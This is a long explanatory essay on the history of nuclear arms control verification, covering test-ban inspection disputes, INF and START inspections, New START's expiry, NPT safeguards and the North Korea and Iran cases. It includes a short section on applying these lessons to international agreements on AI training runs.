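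Small tests were hard to identify because background noise can hide the first movement of a weak event, and weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. A cheater could also weaken the signal by testing in soft rock or by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity.

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But they had measurements from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test. New American data from that October suggested that the scientists had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford say that this assessment turned out to be wrong, but it gave opponents of a ban a strong argument for several years.

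The three governments stopped testing while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the moratorium lasted nearly three years without an agreed inspection system, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Moscow announced the breach, so the Americans learned of it immediately. They tested underground within weeks but did not return to atmospheric testing until the following April. A pledge like the one Fermi and Rabi had wanted for the hydrogen bomb could therefore last for a while, but a state that prepared in secret could get a head start.

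### Seven inspections or three

The Americans wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union. By April 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gave both figures in a letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Most of the earlier figures come from a chronology in Time and from Kennedy's correspondence.

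| Date | Western request per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | 0 |

Khrushchev may have made his offer of late 1962 because he thought he was accepting an American one. He understood the American negotiator Arthur Dean to have offered to accept two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

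The American figure had some basis in seismology. Officials had reached 20 by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, and they lowered the number as research improved. In February 1963 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 such events a year and thought other intelligence might explain up to half of them. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records his discussion with John McCone, the head of the CIA.

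Suppose 25 suspicious events remain, the Americans choose among them at random, and a team sent to the right place always finds the evidence. If one of the 25 is a secret test, three inspections have a 12 percent chance of catching it and seven have a 28 percent chance. If six are tests, the chance of catching at least one is 58 percent with three inspections and 90 percent with seven. With five inspections, a compromise Macmillan suggested exploring, it would be 78 percent.

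Six tests is a realistic number, because an American weapons laboratory had just estimated it would need six or eight to turn a new fusion device into even a limited weapon. Foster's staff likewise thought the Soviets could hide one test, or perhaps a few, but not a meaningful series.

McCone thought they could carry out a series of tests by spreading them over several places. Foster himself estimated that the system might miss explosions of up to one kiloton in granite and 10 to 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. The Hiroshima bomb was about as large as the tuff explosions that might be missed. Extra inspections would not help with an explosion that nobody had noticed. Foster answered that a test of that size in tuff could make the ground sink, which aircraft might see.

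The two sides also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963) sets out the American terms. A team could search an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometres from the ground and from low-flying aircraft, and could drill for evidence. The team would include about 14 American and British experts, with others from neutral countries. The Soviets could keep it out of sensitive defence sites, though the Americans could then cancel the visit without using up one of their seven inspections. The Soviets wanted to settle the number of inspections before discussing such terms, while the West wanted to discuss the terms first.

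At the same meeting the Romanian delegate called the West's science a cover for political aims. He quoted American politicians who admitted that earlier demands had rested on "monumental" errors, including the use of earthquake records from the 1930s. He had a point about the errors, but they don't show that the number was arbitrary. The negotiators could use seismology to estimate how much assurance four more inspections would provide, but not to determine how much they needed.

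Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records an adviser, Llewellyn Thompson, saying that the Soviets would never accept more than five. Thompson was giving an upper limit, so his remark doesn't show that the two sides were close to agreeing on five. He had been more pessimistic the previous summer, when he was ambassador in Moscow. He then expected Khrushchev to accept one or two inspections at most and probably none, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks. He thought Khrushchev feared that inspectors would locate his missiles, and probably cared even more about hiding how weak he was.

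Khrushchev confirmed this in his memoirs, writing that inspectors would have found the Soviets "in a relatively weak position". The United States had roughly seven times as many warheads. His suspicion of American motives also had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate. The two governments were much closer than they had been over the Baruch Plan, but agreeing on a number of inspections between three and seven would probably not have been enough.

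Later events also suggest that verification was only part of the problem. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the negotiators of 1963 had wanted. The nuclear powers still carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty.

### The treaty that needed no inspectors

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The American and British envoys immediately turned to a ban only on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which the West had suggested several times since 1959. Ten days later the three governments had agreed on a text. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

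Each side could check this ban with its "national technical means", its own aircraft, satellites and other instruments outside the rival's territory. This removed the dispute over espionage, but only because the treaty still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The Joint Chiefs approved the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing. The treaty did more for public health than for disarmament, because both sides kept improving their arsenals through underground tests.

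Monitoring explains the treaty's coverage better than its timing, since the same limited ban was already verifiable in 1959. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China was getting worse. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to sign. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on China's weapons programme, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

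### Inspectors on Soviet soil

For the next two decades the superpowers mostly limited what they could count from outside, such as missile silos and submarines. In 1974 they agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later said the Soviets had probably exceeded this limit. But the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same size.

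The two governments settled much of this argument by measuring each other's bombs. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured one near Semipalatinsk the next month. Each team ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the team calculated the size of the explosion from the wave's speed. Both sides could compare this figure with their seismic readings. The 1974 treaty took effect in 1990, with new rules for measuring tests on site.

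The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors also counted the missiles at the start and could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. These inspections ran for 13 years, until 2001.

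Up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where a factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The factory still made a legal missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The Americans therefore checked departing vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20 and could X-ray missile canisters, but had no right to enter the factory. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah on similar terms. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single SS-20 leaving the factory would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed the same kind of clear warning sign, or "red light", for uranium mines.

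The United States had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere, but when the Soviets accepted the idea in 1987, it retreated to a narrower scheme. American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in unrelated defence plants and intelligence facilities.

The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. To avoid finding and counting every warhead, the negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. A Soviet SS-18, for instance, counted as ten warheads, however many it carried. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and inspectors could occasionally look under a missile's nose cone to check that it held no more than its assigned number. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons and locations every six months. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its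 supreme interests, which gave the other side some time to react.

Satellites had made inspection easier to accept, because they had already revealed much of what Khrushchev wanted to hide. The Soviet Union also no longer had a weak arsenal to conceal. By 1986 it had more warheads than the United States, and together the two had over 60,000, so a few hidden missiles would have changed very little.

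But both conditions largely existed by the late 1970s, when Leonid Brezhnev's government still accepted inspectors only in minor cases. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was responsible for much of the change. He stopped Soviet tests for 18 months, let private American scientists install seismometers near Semipalatinsk, and accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe. He wanted to spend less on the arms race and considered openness useful in itself. A government hoping to repeat this success would therefore need good sensors and a rival willing to be inspected.

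In 1996, negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its monitoring network, designed to have 337 stations and laboratories, detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and traces of radioactivity. The network was still under construction in 2006 when it detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms", since no technology can rule out very small explosions. That is true, though the military value of such explosions also matters. The United States, China and several other states have not ratified the treaty, so it is not in force and nobody can yet use its provisions for on-site inspection.

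### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. It counted the warheads actually on each missile and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year.

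President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials want one that covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage. Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START has no successor and doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three nuclear peers.

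In a compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States said that Russia might have exceeded New START's warhead limit "by a small number" during 2024. An excess that small had little military importance because the arsenals were so large. But NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, warns that without shared information each side may plan for the worst case. Russia's offer to keep the limits included no verification, so it would not have solved this problem.

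### What the test-ban dispute suggests about AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws a lesson for AI agreements from the dispute over seven or three inspections. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain amount of compute. He assumes that both countries want warning of what the other is doing, and accepts that a country expecting a decisive lead would not want this.

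He first warns of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. Someone checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how its best laboratory works. He then warns that better monitoring can also improve spying, because a country could use AI to infer more from harmless-looking reports, including old ones. Finally, he argues that no instrument can measure how much doubt is acceptable, so opponents of a treaty can present any imaginable evasion as proof that it is unverifiable.

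Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which makes its rival more doubtful. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

Khrushchev's memoirs support the first warning, and the American reaction to the 1958 test data supports the last. The history of the feedback loop is more mixed. Better seismology helped reduce the American demand from 20 inspections to seven, and satellites later made inspection easier to accept by leaving less to hide. Thompson suggested as early as 1962 that telling Khrushchev how much American intelligence could already see might help disarmament talks. So better monitoring can make agreement easier, especially when it works from outside the country being monitored.

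This may help less with AI. A satellite can locate a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, so the most sensitive information would still be inside. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes enforcing controls on AI fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what information has left its facilities. He also wants experts to test possible evasions under agreed conditions before governments harden their positions. The American terms of 1963 crudely tried to limit what inspectors saw, but they failed to persuade Khrushchev. The Joint Verification Experiment is a more encouraging precedent for joint testing. Its two explosions, in 1988, took place within a year of the decision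 to hold them, whereas the international group of seismologists that Daley cites worked for two decades. But by 1988 both governments wanted the experiment to succeed.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear analyst Panda (2026) advises people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. This is sensible when a cheater needs many violations to gain much, as with nuclear tests. But a single undeclared training run might produce the forbidden model, and in the earlier example seven inspections would catch a single violation only 28 percent of the time. Daley recognises that finding the run after someone has copied the model would be too late, and calls for checks during training. Inspectors would then have to watch large computing clusters continuously, as the Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk, but they would also need to know something about what the clusters were doing.

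## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and why most states have no bomb

While the superpowers argued about inspecting each other, they also worked together, with much more success, to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though dozens could probably have built them.

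### The bargain of 1968

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text reproduced in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and could now do so only by giving up their bombs.

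| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | The five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them. |
| II | All other parties promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. |
| III | Those other parties accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Exporters may supply them with nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards. |
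| IV | Every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to share in the technology. |
| V | The five will share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply. |
| VI | All parties will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. |
| VII | Groups of states may ban nuclear weapons from their own regions. |
| VIII | Amendments need a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board. |
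| X | A party may leave on three months' notice. |

Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, went unused because nobody found a sensible use for them. Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline, and all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect.

Article II forbids bombs but leaves states free to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, which the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had proposed reserving for an international authority. A national enrichment plant is legal under the NPT as long as inspectors can watch it, so other governments have to guess what its owner intends. A state can also legally stockpile the fissile material for a bomb. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker on nuclear risks, goes further in the magazine Asterisk, writing that a state can stay within the rules while coming "a screw's turn from assembling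 a weapon". That is probably too strong, since making the parts of a bomb would arguably count as manufacturing one.

Safeguards also cover only peaceful uses. For example, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and promises not to use the material for explosives.

To leave the NPT, a party must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty gives nobody the power to reject the party's reasons. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

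States that promised not to build bombs got the same promise from their neighbours, under inspection, and could get help with nuclear power. They also had less to fear from inspectors than Stalin did, because they had no nuclear arsenals to find and the IAEA mostly visited civilian plants that their governments had declared. The five nuclear-weapon states, whose military secrets mattered most, did not have to accept safeguards.

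### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A government first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and gives the agency the design of each nuclear plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building to learn where material could be removed. They then divide the plant into areas, and the operator keeps accounts of the material in each area, much as a bank does with money.

At the end of an accounting period, usually a year, the operator measures all the nuclear material in the area and inspectors check the result. They add whatever came in to the opening stock, then subtract whatever went out and the closing stock. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". At most reactors it should be zero, because the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero, because every measurement has some error and some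 material sticks in the pipes.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts the expected error in a material balance at 0.2 percent for an enrichment plant and 1 percent for a plant that reprocesses plutonium. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, ten times what the agency considers enough for a bomb. If inspectors relied on one annual balance and accepted a false alarm one year in twenty, they would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 260 kilograms.

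Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as the books. They seal containers and equipment so that they can see whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and they install cameras where material moves. This lets them measure a container once and then check only that nobody has touched it. In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and carried out 3,136 inspections and other checks at sites.

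The agency bases its goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out a state making one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. The last column shows the deadlines inspectors have traditionally worked to.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection deadline |
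|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

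For the most dangerous materials, the deadline is longer than the time a state needs. A government that had secretly prepared everything else could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and have bomb parts before the next one. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that the quantities are also too large, and that the agency should cut those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to 1 kilogram for plutonium. Physics might justify the change, but the measurement error at the large reprocessing plant in the example would then count as 80 bombs' worth of material instead of ten, so having fewer such plants might be a better solution.

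### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at the same centre and at secret sites elsewhere. The secret programme expanded after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

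Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms gave them much wider powers. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, experts have since concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Iraq's own plants had produced very little enriched uranium, so it could have moved that fast only by using reactor fuel bought abroad and kept under safeguards. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government planned to extract uranium from this fuel between inspections.

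The inspectors' accounts had been correct but incomplete, because the agency had checked what Iraq declared without looking hard for anything it had left out. It responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary second agreement. States that sign it report more, including on their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives the notice as 24 hours, or two hours in some cases. The agency made 183 such visits in 2018. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because enrichment plants release tiny particles of uranium that remain long after the equipment has gone.

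By June 2025, 144 states had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA. But for 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements. This doesn't mean it suspected the other 107. Many of them have almost no nuclear material, and others had not accepted the protocol or had not yet been through the full evaluation.

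Safeguards are also least extensive in the states that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International notes that India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items. The five nuclear-weapon states volunteer selected plants for safeguards and can later withdraw material from them.

Even now a secret site can escape notice. CSIS says the IAEA largely missed the reactor that Syria was building at Al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007. Syria had no Additional Protocol.

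### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since built them, bringing the total to nine. South Africa also built six bombs and dismantled them around 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up.

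Kennedy was describing a danger, though people often treat his remark as a failed prediction. In the more careful secret study behind it, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually did, two of them after 1973. McNamara also expected many other countries to follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of what it had been, but hardly any did.

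Other forecasters made the same mistake. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. After India tested a device in 1974, the CIA listed ten countries that might follow. Robichaud thinks these forecasters went wrong by treating the obstacles as technical. More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and most of those that gave up did so well before they reached the limits of their technical ability.

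### What the statistics can show

Nearly every country has signed the treaty and few have built a bomb, but the treaty may not be the reason so few have. Countries chose whether to sign, and the ones with no interest in nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse.

Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and each of those 20 has a 10 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, whether or not it has joined a treaty. If the other 80 all join but only five of the 20 do, members will start programmes at a rate of about 0.6 percent a year and non-members at 10 percent. The treaty will seem to have cut the rate by a factor of 17, although it had no effect.

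The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely that country was to ratify the NPT. They then matched similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14 percent chance. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb at some point, compared with about 11 percent of members.

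Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so two matched countries may still differ in whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, which supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Their data are also limited, because few countries have ever tried to build a bomb and historians disagree about when some of those programmes began and ended. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

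A separate study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting a nuclear weapons programme, but that countries which already have one become less likely to give it up. The second finding may be another selection effect. If the treaty and its penalties deter the less committed governments, those that go ahead anyway will be the most determined.

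The case histories give better evidence that the treaty had an effect. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's accounts in 1992, and from 2003 they documented much of Iran's secret work. Other governments could then act on these findings. Safeguards may also have deterred some leaders from seeking a bomb, though such decisions rarely leave a record. Fuhrmann and Lupu are probably right that the treaty reduced proliferation, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it did so by a factor of six or by much less.

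### American protection and American threats

The historian Francis Gavin gives more of the credit to the United States. He argues that since 1945 it has pursued a strategy of "inhibition", using alliances, sanctions, treaties, export controls and threats to stop friends as well as enemies from getting the bomb. He considers this as important an aim of American policy as containing communism and promoting open markets. The historians and political scientists who review his argument in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), mostly find it persuasive.

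South Korea and Taiwan are probably his best examples. Both had dangerous neighbours, and both belonged to the NPT when they pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States made South Korea cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant, and it twice forced Taiwan to stop, the second time in 1988. It could do so because both governments depended on it for their defence. The treaty did not remove their desire for a bomb, and American pressure was the main reason they stopped.

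But the United States did not always press so hard. In the 1980s it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, concludes that when non-proliferation conflicted with Cold War strategy, both Washington and Moscow put strategy first. Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, so protection alone was not always enough to stop a state from building one.

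Another reviewer, Hal Brands, asks how much of the restraint in countries such as West Germany and South Korea came from America's promise to defend them and how much from the American troops stationed there, who are harder to withdraw than a promise.

### Two superpowers with the same interest

Gavin's explanation leaves out the Soviet Union. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes the superpowers as working together somewhat like a cartel. Each had learned that an ally with its own bomb becomes hard to control. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China tested one in 1964 after quarrelling with Moscow.

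Each superpower could have tried to restrain its own allies alone, but it would have carried the whole burden, and the other's allies might have armed anyway. By cooperating, the superpowers shared the burden and reduced that risk. They lacked the resources to coerce every state, however, so the arrangement works only if most states comply voluntarily in exchange for the treaty's benefits and the superpowers have to threaten only a few.

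The negotiations fit this account fairly well. The Soviet Union refused to agree to a treaty while the United States kept open the option of a shared NATO nuclear force, which Moscow saw as a way for West Germany to get the bomb. Once Washington gave up that idea, the two governments could agree on a text and press it on their allies. Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to Soviet fear of Germany and to the growing equality between the two arsenals, which made both sides want to settle matters in Europe.

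If Coe and Vaynman are right, the regime had a substantial effect because the superpowers enforced it. A country considering a bomb had to expect opposition from both of them, and could expect them to stop its neighbours from building one too. But the regime survived the end of the Cold War, when there was no longer a second superpower to help enforce it. France and China joined in 1992, Argentina and Brazil joined later in the decade, and the parties agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

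This mechanism would be hard to reproduce in an agreement not to develop a technology. The United States and the Soviet Union were willing to enforce the NPT partly because it let them keep their own weapons. If no state had the technology yet, the states in the agreement would have to police themselves and each other, which is closer to what states failed to do in 1946.

### Countries that did not want the bomb

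Most countries probably never needed much persuading to forgo the bomb. Robichaud argues that the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. A bomb would have been expensive, alarmed their neighbours and been of little use in any conflict they expected. Sweden, a neutral country with no formal ally to protect it, had a serious programme but had largely abandoned it by the time it signed the NPT in 1968.

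This explanation is hard to separate from the others, because the treaty and the alliances changed whether a bomb was worth having. A government that trusts its neighbours not to build a bomb has less reason to want one. Regional agreements also helped build that trust. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and all 33 countries there eventually signed it.

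Seeking a bomb also became harder and riskier over time. After India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its 1974 test, the main nuclear exporters agreed on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and formed a group to restrict the most sensitive exports. NPT membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". It became a barrier when governments backed it with export laws, sanctions and better inspections.

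The explanations seem to apply to different countries. Most of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements have no bomb because they did not want one, and many are small countries that could not have afforded one anyway. American or Soviet protection probably mattered more for the twenty or so industrial countries that could have afforded one. The treaty was most useful for countries in between, whose leaders might have built a bomb if they had been unsure of their neighbours' intentions or less likely to be caught.

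### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. New members had to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it, but North Korea took until 1992. By then it had separated plutonium from the fuel of its reactor at Yongbyon.

North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium and said it had separated plutonium only once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and the next month North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It accused the agency of looking for military secrets on behalf of the United States. CSIS says this won little sympathy abroad because the IAEA had a reputation for independence. But the accusation was more plausible than it sounded, since the CIA later infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq.

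North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months ran out. Under an agreement with the United States in October 1994, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, after the Americans accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was out of the treaty. It claimed it owed only one more day's notice, because it had already given the rest in 1993.

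North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. CSIS points out that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its safeguards. That is true as far as anyone knows, but North Korea made its first plutonium while it was a member of the treaty.

The main failure with North Korea was in the response to its violations, which was Fred Iklé's problem of what to do after detection. Inspectors found the false declaration within months of getting access, and the withdrawal from the treaty gave the world almost four years' warning of the nuclear test. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. China did not want North Korea to collapse, and North Korean artillery could have killed large numbers of people in Seoul if anyone had attacked.

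### Iran, from inspection to war

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed that it was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Over the next few years, IAEA reports described a long record of undeclared nuclear work.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The American government estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could follow uranium from the mines onwards and monitor centrifuge production. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

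The agreement came closer than the NPT to the clear limits that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had proposed. Enriching to 20 percent, which the NPT permits under safeguards, counted as a violation whatever Iran meant to do with the uranium. But the main restrictions were temporary, and critics argued that Iran could wait until they expired and then legally build a large programme.

The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this uranium, which by the IAEA's measure was enough for more than ten bombs if enriched further. Iran had already done most of the work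 of enriching it to weapons grade.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) responded to the agency's board, which had asked for a full account of possible undeclared material in Iran. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites there.

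The attacks damaged the enrichment plants but also stopped the inspections. Afterwards the IAEA asked Iran for a special report on where its enriched uranium was (IAEA, 2025). In November its director general told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had spared, but that restoring full inspections needed more engagement (IAEA, 2025). By then earlier UN resolutions against Iran were back in effect, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the same meeting, though Russia and China disputed this.

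Iran says that the United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026. Perry World House judged later that year that US and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not succeeded so far.

Supporters of the strikes on Iran can argue that inspectors had reported violations for two decades, that the strikes finally enforced the treaty, and that Iran still has no bomb, as far as anyone knows. Opponents can argue that the 2015 agreement had given a year's warning with much less harm, and that other governments will learn from the bombing of safeguarded sites that inspection offers no protection. Governments weighing whether to stay in the NPT are likely to notice that Iran was attacked while still a member, whereas North Korea left, built a bomb, and has not been attacked.

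### The 2026 review conference

The parties review the treaty about every five years. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in 2026 and failed to agree on a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

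The last obstacle was a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided on 22 May not to put the text forward.

The sentence added little to Article II, which already forbids Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The dispute was about singling out Iran without mentioning the countries that had bombed it. Negotiators had already cut a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

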